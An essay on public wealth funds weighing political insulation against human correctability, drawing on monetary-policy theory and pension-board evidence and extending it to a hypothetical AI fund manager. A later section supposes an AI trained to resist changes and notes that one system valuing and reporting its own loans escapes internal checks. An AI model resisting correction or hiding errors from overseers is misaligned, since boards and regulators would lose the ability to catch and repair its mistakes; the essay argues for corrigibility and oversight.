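# Insulation from politics versus human correctability of an AI fund manager

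## Public funds, their managers and what an AI manager would change

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns, usually built up from a windfall such as oil revenue or from budget surpluses. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, traces the idea to mid-nineteenth-century Texas, which put the proceeds of public land sales into a fund for schools, and then to Kuwait and Kiribati, which saved income from oil and phosphate in the 1950s. A public pension reserve fund is similar, but the state sets the money aside, from workers' contributions or from the budget, to help pay future public pensions. Canada and New Zealand have large ones. Despite its name, Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is a sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest. It holds oil and gas revenue, and no pensioner has a claim on it.

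In the early 2000s about 40 large sovereign funds held $2–3 trillion in foreign assets. By October 2025 there were more than 100, with $11–12 trillion, according to the International Monetary Fund's general counsel, Liu (2025), in *Making Sovereign Wealth Funds Resilient, Responsible, and Ready*. Some are stabilisation funds, which support the budget when commodity prices fall. These are often just accounts that a central bank keeps in safe foreign assets. Savings funds hold wealth for later generations and more often have their own board and staff. Liu also described funds investing more at home, in sectors that governments pick as priorities, and warned that this raises political risk. Politicians can use a fund to win votes more easily if it can buy a local steelworks than if it owns only foreign shares.

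### The chain of authority

Authority over such a fund usually passes from the legislature to a ministry, then to a board, and then to a manager. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance framework* describes Norway's arrangement, which is one example. The Storting, Norway's parliament, passed the Government Pension Fund Act, which makes the finance ministry responsible for the fund. The ministry writes the mandate, which sets the objective, permitted assets and risk limits. The central bank, Norges Bank, carries out the mandate. Its executive board is responsible for the result and delegates the daily work to a division of the bank, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). According to NBIM's *Governance model*, the division's chief executive then gives its leaders narrower mandates.

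Norway's parliament debates any choice that matters for the fund's overall risk before anyone acts on it, according to *GAPP Principle 7*, part of the government's account of how it meets an international code for sovereign funds. The fund's mandate is to earn the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable risk. It sets a benchmark of 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds, and it caps unlisted property at 7 percent of the fund and renewable energy infrastructure at 2 percent. The central bank decides which shares to buy and how to vote them, and NBIM's *Strategy 28*, the plan for 2026 to 2028, describes these decisions as independent of the ministry. In some other countries, a minister can send the board a formal written instruction, called a ministerial direction.

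The separation is real but incomplete. Ministers cannot pick shares, but the government appoints all nine members of the executive board, which oversees the people who do. The governor and two deputies serve six-year terms, the six outside members serve four-year terms, and nobody may stay longer than twelve years. Norwegian parliaments also last four years, so a government that serves a full term fills or renews every outside seat, two thirds of the board.

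### A shipbuilder and a loan book

Suppose a country has a fund like this, and four months before an election, a shipbuilder with 6,000 workers in a marginal district is about to fail. The finance minister wants the fund to buy a large block of the company's shares, but the manager thinks they are worthless and declines. The minister cannot order the purchase because the law leaves individual investments to the manager. This is an example of insulation, meaning the legal and practical barriers that keep elected officials from steering a fund's investments.

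A year later the manager makes a serious mistake. It has been buying private loans and valuing them with a data feed that counts postponed interest as paid. Its risk reports use the same feed, so the loans look healthy to the board. A bank supervisor with separate access to the borrowers' accounts works out that many of the loans are bad and tells the ministry. The minister has no power to act on this. The board does, but it relies on the manager for information, and the manager disagrees with the supervisor, so the fund keeps buying. The country lacks correctability, the ability of authorised people to stop, reverse, redirect or replace the fund's manager in time.

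If the minister could step in to correct errors but never for political ends, somebody would have to judge which interventions really corrected errors. In the first case, the minister would have claimed to be correcting one, saying that the manager had undervalued a sound shipbuilder. Whoever judges such claims becomes the obvious target for political capture, meaning the use of the fund for the private or electoral ends of those who control it.

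A law can distinguish the two cases without guessing at motives, because the rescue requires the fund to buy a particular asset, while the repair requires it only to stop buying. An authority that could halt purchases but never order one could have contained the damage to the loan book, but it could not have saved the shipbuilder directly. A minister with that power might still have saved it indirectly, by freezing the whole fund and offering to lift the freeze once the manager bought some shipbuilding shares.

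### Four kinds of correction

An override is any act by which an outside authority imposes its decision over the manager's. Halting a purchase is different from ordering one, so it helps to separate four kinds of correction, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

| Correction | What it does | How a politician could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts action, such as new purchases or sales | Freeze the fund until the manager grants a favour |
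| Reverse | Undoes a past decision, for instance by selling what the manager bought | Make the fund buy back shares in an ally's company |
| Redirect | Changes the goal or the limits | Add "protect domestic jobs" to the mandate before an election |
| Replace | Changes the manager | Install a loyal one |

A stop would have been the mildest of these for the loan book, but it isn't neutral for a fund that holds shares and bonds. The halted fund still owns all its assets, so it keeps receiving dividends and has shareholder votes to cast, while its mix of shares and bonds drifts away from the benchmark.

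The words "in time" in the definition of correctability matter as much as the list of powers. NBIM handles 49 million transactions a year, or nearly 200,000 per trading day. Most are routine, but if a board needed a week to agree on a halt, roughly a million would go through first. Redirecting the fund takes far longer. Any change to its index-based strategy must come from parliament and normally takes years, as Fouche (2026) noted for Reuters in *Norway wealth fund posts record $184 billion profit*. That delay protects the fund from a hasty minister, but it would also delay the repair of a mandate that turned out to be wrong.

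The line between the levels can also move. The finance ministry has issued temporary ethical guidelines for the fund, and while they apply, Norges Bank makes no decisions to exclude companies or place them under observation. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reported that an expert committee recommended in October 2026 that the bank have more responsibility for following up the companies it owns. Such changes affect who decides as well as what the fund may hold.

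### How far AI has entered fund management

Nobody has publicly reported a national fund that an AI runs. Norway's fund has described its use of AI in unusual detail, and people still make the investment decisions there. Interest in AI extends beyond Norway. *Annual Review 2026* (2026), from the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, mentions an "AI Flagship Initiative".

In March 2026 about half of the fund's 700 employees were building their own tools with Anthropic's language model Claude, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*. Fund officials said that AI systems would eventually make some investment decisions under human supervision, but not yet, because the tools still made errors. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning, expected that staff would one day trust an AI agent with certain decisions and "just monitor what it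 does". The fund already used AI to analyse when to trade and when to wait.

Later accounts show wider use, with the same division of labour. Nicolai Tangen, NBIM's chief executive, told parliament in May that all 680 employees used AI daily and that more than half wrote code. In the speech, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (Tangen, 2026), he put the productivity gain at over 20 percent, a figure based on employees' reports of their own usage. He also said that trading costs had fallen 30 percent between 2023 and 2025, a cut worth 4.8 billion kroner, and that AI accounted for a significant part of it, though not all. In June, *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) described an AI system that screens some 7,000 portfolio companies for trouble such as supply-chain disruption and passes what it flags to human analysts.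 The fund's dedicated AI team had only ten members in October, according to Digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026).

According to NBIM's strategy, machines already handle 98 percent of its transactions without manual work, but this automation covers only execution. A person, or a rule that a person approved, has decided what the fund should hold, and software carries out the orders. In the strategy, NBIM promises that technology "will augment our judgment, not replace it".

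Kirkeberg expects people to move from approving decisions to monitoring them, which is a bigger change than it sounds. When a portfolio manager must approve each purchase, they can reject a bad one before any money moves, without needing a formal power to intervene. Once people only monitor, the purchase has already happened by the time they object, and they need to stop the system and reverse what it did. The reason officials gave for waiting may not hold for long either, because it was a judgement on the tools of early 2026, and AI systems have improved a good deal since.

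If an AI took over the manager's whole job, a mistake in the loan book would be harder to catch from the inside. A human-run fund has hundreds of employees, any of whom may notice something odd, argue about it, resign over it or call a journalist. If one system chooses the loans, values them and writes the report to the board, most of those chances disappear, and a larger share of serious mistakes will be visible only to outsiders. That is a reason to have stronger powers to correct an AI manager than a human one.

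An AI manager would also change the shipbuilder's case. It has no later career for a minister to promote or ruin, which removes one route of pressure. But whoever writes its instructions can steer it without persuading hundreds of professionals, and perhaps without their noticing. The case for insulation therefore also gets stronger, and the fund now needs insulation from the people who configure the system as well as from the minister.

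There is no AI-run fund to study, so the evidence has to come from human-run funds and central banks, automated trading, and experiments on AI systems. Each is only partly comparable to an AI-run fund. Central bankers can feel shame and face lawsuits, trading programs act fast but on narrow tasks, and a model that accepts shutdown in a test has not been managing a nation's savings.

### A fund that owns most of the economy

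The funds discussed so far are large but own only a small part of what they invest in. A harder, hypothetical case is an economy-wide fund that owns most of a country's productive capital (its factories, data centres, software and commercial land) and pays the income that people live on. Such a fund could appeal to a country where machines do most of the work and wages no longer support most households.

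Some current proposals would move slightly toward public ownership of most capital. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent levy on AI companies, payable to the US government in shares. That same month President Trump, who had ordered plans for a US sovereign fund in 2025, talked of AI companies "giving back something to the public". The government has also taken stakes in Intel and US Steel, as Zuckerman recounts. These steps fall far short of public ownership of most capital, but if a handful of AI companies came to do much of an economy's work, owning half of their shares would bring the public much closer to it.

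Norway shows how much a country can depend on a fund at today's scale. Withdrawals pay for 25 percent of the national budget, under a rule that limits spending to 3 percent of the fund a year. In August 2026 the fund's chief worked through the effects of a depression on the fund in *The Finance Speech* (Tangen 2026). Shares make up about 70 percent of the fund. If they lost 80 percent of their value, the fund would shrink by 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8), from 22,000 billion kroner to under 10,000 billion. Three percent of what remained would be about 290 billion kroner a year, about half the 579 billion in the 2026 budget. The lost half equals the defence budget plus the running costs of every hospital in Norway. Taxes cover the other three quarters of Norwegian public spending, and most Norwegians live on wages. A household that lived entirely on the payout of an economy-wide fund would lose half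 its income in the same crash.

Three things would change for anyone trying to correct the manager of such a fund.

The first is that the fund would have no outside market to sell to. Norway's fund owns on average 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, and NBIM (2026) bases its influence on being a minority shareholder. Other investors can buy what it sells. If one fund owned most of a country's capital, residents could not afford to buy back a large part of it, and selling to foreigners would hand them control of the economy. Such a fund might be unable to make a reversal that takes Norway's fund some days of trading. A market also helps to expose mistakes. Anyone can learn that Norway's fund trailed its benchmark by 0.28 percentage points in 2025, because millions of other investors set the prices in that benchmark. If one fund were most of the market, there would be little to compare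 its results with.

An AI manager would also have no rival of similar size. NBIM already hires outside firms for specialised markets, and a government that lost confidence in NBIM could try to spread the portfolio among the world's big asset managers. But no firm would have experience of running most of an economy, and the closest substitute might be another AI system from the same developer, with the same faults. A legislature could reduce this problem by splitting the capital among several funds with different managers from the start. It would then have to prevent the funds from merging or all relying on the same model.

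Finally, every citizen would depend on the fund, so a freeze that interrupted payments would reach every household within a month. Officials would therefore hesitate to order one even with good evidence of an error. The temptation to interfere would also be greater than in the shipbuilder's case, which involved 6,000 jobs in one district, because a minister who could redirect the fund could promise the whole electorate a higher payout just before the vote.

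## Why governments bind their own hands

Two years before an election, a finance minister may know that raising a fund's payout just before the vote would be a mistake, and still do it when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. A policy that looks best in advance no longer looks best when the government has to carry it out. This problem gives a government a reason to limit its own powers even if nobody disputes its goals.

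*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses houses on a flood plain to illustrate the problem. Society would rather have no houses there, but once people have built them, the best thing the government can do is protect them with dams and levees. Builders can work this out, so they build, and the government pays for defences it never wanted. A law against building would help, but announcing that there will be no levees doesn't, because everyone knows what the government will prefer once families live there.

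At each point, the government in this story picks the best action for the whole future, given the situation it faces. It still does badly, because people act on what they expect it to do later and have already acted by the time it chooses. The failing shipbuilder is much like a house on the flood plain. If its owners and lenders expect the fund to rescue it, they will take more risks and keep smaller reserves. If the fund could not buy the shares, they would behave differently years before any crisis.

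### The inflation bias

Most of the later theory is about central banks. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, considered a policymaker who chooses the inflation rate π after the public has formed an expectation πᵉ. The policymaker wants to minimise a loss, z:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the cost of inflation, which rises faster as inflation gets higher. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, such as extra jobs or a fall in the real value of government debt. The positive numbers a and b set how much each term matters.

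The policymaker takes the public's expectation as given. Raising inflation slightly adds to the loss at a rate of aπ and reduces it at a rate of b, so the best choice is π = b/a. But the public can do the same calculation, so it expects b/a and is not surprised. The result is excess inflation of b/a, called the inflation bias, and a loss of b²/(2a) with no benefit in return. If a is 1 and b is 4, inflation is 4 percent and the loss is 8. A policymaker who could commit to zero inflation would have a loss of zero.

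The commitment is hard to keep because the policymaker gains by breaking it. Once the public expects zero inflation, the policymaker can produce 4 percent by surprise and bring the loss down to −8, which is a gain. Barro and Gordon asked whether concern for reputation could prevent this. In their model, the public responds to a broken promise by expecting the high rate for one period. That punishment raises the policymaker's loss by 8, as much as cheating lowered it, but it comes a period later and so counts for less. A promise of zero inflation is therefore not credible. If the policymaker gives the next period half the weight of this one, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is a third of b/a, or about 1.3 percent in the example.

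### A manager with different preferences

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed delegating monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Expected and actual inflation both fall as a result, but such a banker does too little to protect jobs when the economy suffers a large shock.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose output equals its normal level plus surprise inflation plus a shock that is equally likely to be +3 or −3. Society's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between output and a target 2 points above normal. The public forms its expectation of inflation before the shock, and the manager acts after it.

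| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Fall in output after a shock of −3 | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 2 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| A banker who gives output half as much weight | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| A banker with the government's weights but an inflation target of −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The moderately conservative banker does better than the government, but the one who cares only about inflation does worse. Rogoff found that, in general, the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. The government already responds to shocks in the best way, so a slightly stricter banker responds almost as well and lowers inflation noticeably. A banker who cares only about inflation could soften the shocks a good deal by tolerating a little inflation, with almost no harm.

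The last row follows Svensson's later proposal in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. Lowering the banker's target removes the bias without changing the response to shocks. For a fund, this suggests that adjusting the goal in the mandate may work better than looking for a manager with an extreme temperament.

Strictness has also done harm in practice. Debelle and Fischer observed in the 1990s that Germany had still gone through two big recessions since 1980 to keep inflation low, even though its central bank, the Bundesbank, supposedly had enormous credibility. A fund manager as averse to withdrawals as the Bundesbank was to inflation might refuse to sell assets during a war.

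### The same temptation in a fund

Expectations explain why a shipbuilder's lenders become careless, but a fund also faces the simpler problem of impatience. Kydland and Prescott said that their result did not depend on impatience, though it does appear in central banking. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, pointed out that looser monetary policy starts to raise employment within two or three months, while the inflation comes after a year or two, so a more impatient policymaker will cause more inflation.

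Suppose that diverting money from a fund to a popular project brings an immediate benefit of 3 and a loss of 5 a year later. The government gives full weight to the present and half weight to anything later, whether it is one year away or two. A year before the decision, the benefit and the loss both get half weight, so the plan is worth 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, and the government wants the law to forbid it. On the day of the decision, the benefit gets full weight and the plan is worth 3 − 2.5 = +0.5. The government goes ahead, although nothing about the project has changed.

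This depends on how the government discounts the future. If the weight halved again with each further year, the diversion would be worth 1.5 − 1.25 = +0.25 a year ahead and +0.5 on the day. The government would favour it at both points and would not want to bind itself. The inconsistency comes from the special weight on the present, which an approaching election could plausibly create.

Impatience can also stop a government from correcting a mistake. Suppose admitting the losses on a bad loan book causes 3 units of embarrassment immediately and prevents 5 units of harm later, and the minister gives future effects half weight. Planned a year ahead, the admission is worth +1, but on the day it is worth −0.5, so the minister puts it off. Keeping ministers away from the fund's investments doesn't address this problem. A rule that automatically halted new lending once an outside auditor reported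 losses above a set level might help.

### Taking the power back

McCallum made the best-known objection to delegation in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that a government that can appoint a strict central banker or write a contract for one can also dismiss the banker or cancel the contract. Contracts therefore "merely relocate" the motive to break promises. He also argued that a central bank without a binding commitment can simply choose not to produce too much inflation.

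Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, rejected the claim that central bankers could "just do it" in his lecture *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (2004). If they could, he argued, somebody would have to explain why only some of them do. But he agreed that no outside enforcer can hold a whole society to its own decisions. Shortly before his lecture, the European Union's finance ministers had suspended a central part of their own budget rules, the excessive deficit procedure, against France and Germany.

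The usual reply to McCallum is that taking the power back hurts the government. Jensen (1997) modeled this formally in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, and Rotondi (2000) set out and then disputed the model in a paper with the same title. In the model, the government announces a penalty on its banker for inflation and can change it after the public has formed its expectations. Changing the penalty adds a loss for the government that rises with the square of the change. If the inflation bias would otherwise be 2, as in the table, giving this loss a weight of one quarter in the government's total loss reduces the bias to 1, and a weight of 1 reduces it to 0.4, but only an infinite weight removes it.

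So McCallum is right that the motive remains, but a moderate burden on the government can still prevent much of the damage. In the fund example, the government gains only 0.5 by diverting the money, so any procedure that imposes a burden greater than 0.5 is enough to deter it. If the immediate benefit were 6 instead of 3, the gain would be 3.5, and the same procedure might fail.

Jensen also found that when the government and the public deal with each other repeatedly, the cost of changing the arrangement weakens the punishment for a broken promise, which can make the ideal policy harder to sustain. Rotondi answered that a central banker with a reputation of their own can restrain the government. In *Deus ex machina*, Bilbiie (2006) went further than Jensen and argued that a government without the power to commit would never choose the ideal contract. For a fund, this means a government that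 wants to spend the money this year won't pass a strict law that takes effect today, but it might pass one that takes effect next year.

Delay is probably the easiest obstacle to set up. In a 1986 conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff argued that delegation helps even if the legislature can revoke it, "provided that the revocation process takes time". If repealing a fund law takes a year, the government has to start the repeal while both the benefit and the cost of the diversion are in the future. It then values the diversion at −1 and leaves the law alone. This works without a penalty, but only if the delay lasts longer than the temptation.

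Procedural hurdles help protect an independent institution when somebody wants to use them. Rogoff thought that hearings and debates could slow a government trying to override its central bank, because some groups, such as creditors, lose from surprise inflation and will fight it. He was considering the view that the bank's independence is a "mere veil", which the government would tear away as soon as the bank defied it. If the whole legislature agreed on a measure, nobody would use the procedures to delay it. Legislators could all agree on a pre-election bonus from an economy-wide fund, because those who would pay for it later might be too young to vote.

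Rotondi described models in which delegation works because the public can see its terms, even if it cannot observe every policy action. Jensen objected that these models assume there are no secret deals, when a government might announce a strict contract and quietly offer the banker something to ignore it.

Evidence from central banks fits the idea that a law's strength depends on the political system around it. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compared inflation before and after countries made their central banks more independent. Inflation fell mainly where the political system placed intermediate limits on those in power. Countries with strong limits had less inflation to reduce, and where limits were weak, politicians could ignore the reform. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more autonomy in 1995, with little effect on later policy. These are correlations,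 and many countries reformed their central banks as part of a wider programme against inflation.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found signs that politicians switched to other tools. After Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, inflation fell but government spending rose as a share of the economy. A minister who cannot raid a fund may similarly borrow more because the fund exists.

King argued that a society should not want to bind itself completely, because it cannot foresee every situation and will learn things that change its mind. He cited George Mason, who hated paper money but did not want the US constitution to forbid Congress from issuing it, because he "could not foresee all emergencies". A fund law that nobody could change would stop a greedy government, but it would also preserve any mistake in the mandate.

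### An AI as a commitment device

An AI manager's aims might be easier to check than those of the central banker in Rogoff's scheme. The economist Canzoneri had objected that the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. Rogoff replied that people can learn something from a candidate's career, past statements and friends. With an AI, outsiders could test copies of the system on thousands of invented crises and ministerial requests, though it might still behave differently in situations no tester had imagined. The AI also has no later career and no donors to repay, and nothing obliges it to become less patient as an election approaches.

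An AI fund manager's mandate could also be more explicit than a central banker's. In *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023) complained that "no one has seen" the contract that supposedly binds central banks. A government could publish an AI manager's full instructions and test results.

But the AI's owner can retrain it, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas dismissing a central bank governor attracts attention and requires the government to find a successor. This strengthens McCallum's objection. In the version of Jensen's model above, if the weight on the cost of taking power back fell from 1 to one quarter, the bias would rise from 0.4 to 1.

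The commitment is therefore only as firm as the limits on changing the AI's training and mandate. A government that wanted to bind itself would need to announce any change to the model, its instructions or its data sources, and wait before making it. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the model's files so that outsiders could detect a secret change, although it would not show them what the change did. The same limits would have to apply to the company that built the model, which might be able to alter it without asking the government.

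Training the AI to resist changes would prevent people from correcting its mistakes as well as from raiding the fund, although it would look like a stronger commitment. Because those mistakes can be serious, the fund needs a corrigible manager, meaning an AI system that accepts correction and shutdown by its authorised overseers and does not work against them. But corrigibility alone does not bind the government. If the law makes the minister the only overseer, the system will accept the minister's change of goal just before an election. The commitment therefore has to come from legal limits on who may change the system and how quickly.

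### Disagreement over goals

The argument so far applies to a government that, at a calmer moment, would want to forbid its own later choice. Many disputes over public money arise instead because citizens have conflicting goals. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, noted that it is easy to see why citizens complain about government in such cases. Kydland and Prescott showed, surprisingly, that policy can go wrong even when every household wants the same thing.

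Suppose a political party puts the later cost of the popular project at 2 instead of 5, because it values the industry the project would leave behind. To this party the project is worth 1.5 − 1 = +0.5 a year ahead and 3 − 1 = +2 on the day. It wants the project both times, so it has no temptation to guard against. It disagrees with the people who wrote the fund law about the later cost, and insulation gives them their way without settling who is right.

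Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, makes this kind of charge against independent central banks, which he says entrench "neoliberal interests". His wider criticism of the economics is contentious, but the concern is fair when applied to funds. A ban on domestic investment protects savings from election-year rescues, but it also rules out using public wealth to build industry at home, a choice voters can reasonably disagree about.

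Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two cases apart, since a minister who gives in to temptation will probably call it conviction. A partial test is to ask whether the minister would support the same change if it took effect only after the next election. In these examples, the tempted government would refuse because it values the delayed plan at −1, while the party that disagrees would accept because it values the plan at +0.5. But a government that expects to lose might also vote for a delayed change to bind the winner.

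## What political influence does to fund returns

Before Norway had an oil fund, it spent most of its oil money as it came in. In the 1970s and 1980s, some of it went to dying industries such as shipbuilding, where it kept yards open for a few more years but couldn't save them. Much of the money for new businesses went to friends and relatives of politicians and officials. Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013), in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, used this history to explain why a country might want a fund. But setting up a fund doesn't remove politicians from the decisions, and many funds have them on their boards.

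The best evidence on how political influence affects returns comes from the United States, where states and cities run hundreds of pension funds for teachers, police officers and other public workers. The funds do the same basic job, but some have many politicians on their boards and others have none.

### Politicians on pension boards

In *Political Representation and Governance*, Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018) studied private equity, their term for pools of money that outside firms invest in unlisted companies, start-ups and property. They matched 13,559 of these investments, made by 212 public pension funds between 1990 and 2011, to the people on the fund's board in the year of each investment. Each private equity investment has a clear starting date, but this matching would be hard to do for listed shares, which funds buy and sell all the time.

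The study measured the net internal rate of return, which is roughly the yearly rate at which the invested money grew after fees. It compared officials with plan members (workers or pensioners in the scheme) who were appointed to the board. For each extra ten percentage points of seats held by officials, the return was 0.9 points lower if another official had appointed them and 0.5 points lower if they sat on the board by virtue of their office, as state treasurers often do. For plan members elected to the board, the return was 0.2 to 0.4 points lower.

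One seat on a nine-member board is about 11 percent of the seats, so replacing an appointed plan member with an appointed official is associated with annual returns about one percentage point lower. The average return on these investments at 46 of the largest funds was 10.8 percent. At that rate, $100 million grows to $167 million in five years, compared with $160 million at 9.8 percent.

Poor returns probably don't explain why politicians sit on the worst-performing boards, because the rules that assign the seats are old. Texas fixed the make-up of its teachers' fund board in 1974, and county funds in California follow a law from 1937. Private equity became an important part of pension portfolios much later, so the legislators who assigned the seats can't have been reacting to its returns. Only 37 of the 212 funds changed the make-up of their boards during the study, and the result holds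 without them.

Even though the statutes are old, a shared cause could still explain both the politicians' seats and the low returns. A state with a tradition of patronage might have given politicians many seats in 1970 and still have had weak auditors in 2005, which could lower returns whoever was on the board. Andonov and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing funds within the same state, and they still found the gap. Those funds could differ in other ways, such as the quality of their staff, so the study is the strongest on this question but weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned seats at random.

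Risk avoidance alone doesn't explain the lower returns of boards with many officials, because their worst investments also did worse. Andonov and colleagues compared each investment with others of the same type and year. The worst 5 percent of investments fell at least 21.5 points short of the average at funds with many officials who sat on the board by virtue of their office, compared with at least 15.7 points at funds with none.

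### Favouritism, corruption or ignorance

Officials might choose investments badly because they favour ones that win them support, are repaying donors or taking bribes, or don't understand investing. Andonov and colleagues found evidence for favouritism and corruption, but little for ignorance.

Boards with more officials put more money into private equity funds from their own state, mainly in property and venture capital. They also chose smaller funds, with less experienced managers and fewer other investors. Andonov and colleagues estimated that these choices explain about half of the shortfall. Investments meant to help a local economy returned about 6 percentage points a year less than others, but they are only part of the explanation, because boards with more officials still had lower returns after the economists left out these and all other in-state investments.

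To test for corruption, the researchers looked at the finance industry's donations to politicians on the boards. At a fund managing $10 billion, an extra $100,000 in donations was associated with a return 0.24 percentage points lower. This is consistent with politicians trading favours for donations but doesn't prove it, since weak investment firms might donate most where officials already tend to hire firms like them.

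One study used the biographies of 1,185 pension fund board members to test whether ignorance explained poor returns. Boards with more financial experience earned higher returns, and a lack of experience explained most or all of the poor results of plan members elected to the boards. In May 2014, for instance, a school band director on the board of the Illinois teachers' fund proposed committing up to $20 million to a venture capital fund.

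The officials had relatively strong financial education and experience, and their returns were still lower after the economists accounted for this, so ignorance doesn't explain their results. Paul Silvester, a former Connecticut state treasurer, had an MBA and had been an investment banker. He took bribes to direct pension money to certain private equity funds, one of which returned 8 cents for each dollar the state put in. Training might help a teacher who has to vote on a venture capital fund, but it would do little to stop a treasurer who knows which investment is best and has a reason to choose another.

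### Shares in local companies

Investing close to home can lower a fund's returns, but it can also raise them, because a fund may know local companies better than outsiders do. Hochberg and Rauh (2013), in *Local Overweighting and Underperformance*, found that public pension funds held too much in-state private equity and earned less as a result. But Brown, Pollet and Weisbenner (2012) found that the local listed companies in state funds' portfolios did better than the others.

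In *The influence of political bias in state pension funds*, Bradley, Pantzalis and Yuan (2016) helped explain the difference by separating out politically connected companies. They studied the shares that 16 state funds held between 1999 and 2009. On average, the funds' holdings exceeded market share by 23 percent for local companies that donated to home-state politicians and by 17 percent for those that lobbied. Local companies without these ties did well in the year after a fund bought them, but the connected ones did significantly worse.

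The tilt towards donors varied between funds and over time. When it was one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) larger, the fund's return on shares was about 0.28 percentage points lower per quarter. For the average fund, with $21 billion in shares, that comes to about $235 million a year. Funds also tended to sell connected local shares too early after gains and keep them too long after losses, which they didn't do with other shares.

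Bradley and colleagues also found five funds whose boards had become more political and compared them with five similar funds. The funds with more political boards bought more shares in connected companies after the change. Their returns got worse, but this was statistically clear only after adjusting for other factors, and five funds is a very small sample.

Tu, Wen and colleagues found in *The Invisible Handshake* that listed companies donate more to a state's politicians when the state's pension funds own more of their shares, possibly in return for the investment.

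### Sovereign wealth funds

Sovereign wealth funds are harder to study because many publish little about their returns, so Bernstein and colleagues looked at their deals instead. They studied 2,662 deals, mostly takeovers and purchases of large stakes, that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds whose management included political leaders made 45 percent of their deals at home, compared with 31 percent for the other funds. When they gave larger deals more weight and adjusted for the use of outside managers, the gap grew to 41 percentage points.

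Funds with political leaders also bought into more expensive industries. The ratio of share prices to yearly profits averaged 25.6 across the industries in the sample, and it was about 4 higher in the industries these funds chose. Over the next year, the percentage change in the ratio was 4.2 points lower in these industries than in those that other funds chose, which suggests that the politically led funds had overpaid rather than picked industries with good prospects.

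Bernstein and colleagues wrote that they were "not able to disentangle causality". They knew who ran each fund only as of 2008, after the last deal in the sample, and only seven of the funds had political leaders in their management. A government that wants to build up industry at home might put ministers in charge of its fund and also tell it to buy domestic companies, in which case removing the ministers would change little. The pattern was also too weak to be statistically significant when the economists used operating profits instead of share prices.

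Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss (2017), in *Taming Leviathan*, studied 1,018 purchases of company shares by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012. In the three days around each announcement, the company's share price rose by an average of 0.5 percent beyond what the general market would predict, compared with 1.8 percent after similar purchases by private investors. The gap was larger for funds from autocracies (1.6 points) than for those from democracies (1.1 points). These price changes reflect what investors expect the new owner to do to the company, which may differ from what the fund itself earns.

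Some of the results favour public ownership. Markets reacted better to funds from democracies when those funds took large or controlling stakes in a company, perhaps because investors expected them to supervise its managers well. But there were only four such funds, from Norway, Australia, South Korea and Malaysia.

Evidence on the boards of sovereign funds is also mixed. A study by Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson found the worst results at highly politicised funds, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When (and Where) Activist Investing Goes Wrong*. Using the same set of purchases, Bortolotti and colleagues later found no link between the price gap and the share of a fund's directors who came from the private sector.

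*Are Sovereign Wealth Funds' Investments Politically Biased?*, an OECD working paper, compared sovereign funds' shareholdings with those of mutual funds and found no large difference. This is evidence against the idea that sovereign funds invest mainly for political reasons. It is weaker evidence against occasional favours, because a few political purchases would barely change the totals.

### Politicians who forbid investments

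In the 2020s, several US states began restricting what their pension funds could own or whom they could hire. Five states, including New York and California, barred investments in industries such as coal or weapons. Others, starting with Texas in 2021, barred dealings with financial firms they accused of boycotting energy companies. *(Don't) Go Woke, Go Broke?* (Borrelli, 2025) followed 228 state and local pension plans from 2000 to 2023, 87 of which came under such a restriction.

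After a restriction, plans cut their allocation to equities by 3.1 percentage points and put more into hedge funds and property, which charge higher fees. Borrelli estimated that such shifts raised fees by up to 5.9 percent, or about $28 million a year, and found that returns got worse. Employment in the energy and firearms industries showed no clear improvement, but leading officials in the states with restrictions got about two more articles a year in major news outlets. The restrictions all date from 2020 or later, so Borrelli could follow their effects for only a few years, a short time for judging property and hedge funds.

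These politicians redirected the managers without picking any purchases themselves, and the managers responded with a shift that the rules did not require. An AI manager could also respond unexpectedly when a legislature narrows its mandate, so it would be worth testing the system's response before the new limits take effect.

### What the return figures leave out

The losses in private equity overstate the damage to a whole fund. In 2016, CalPERS, the main pension fund for California's public employees, had almost a fifth of its money in such assets. Losing one percentage point of return on them would lower the whole fund's return by about 0.2 points, if the board did no harm elsewhere. Evidence on whole funds is weaker. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, in *Does Public Pension Board Composition Impact Returns?*, scored the boards of 145 funds on features such as their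 size, composition and members' tenure. It concluded only that a higher score "could be associated" with higher returns over ten years.

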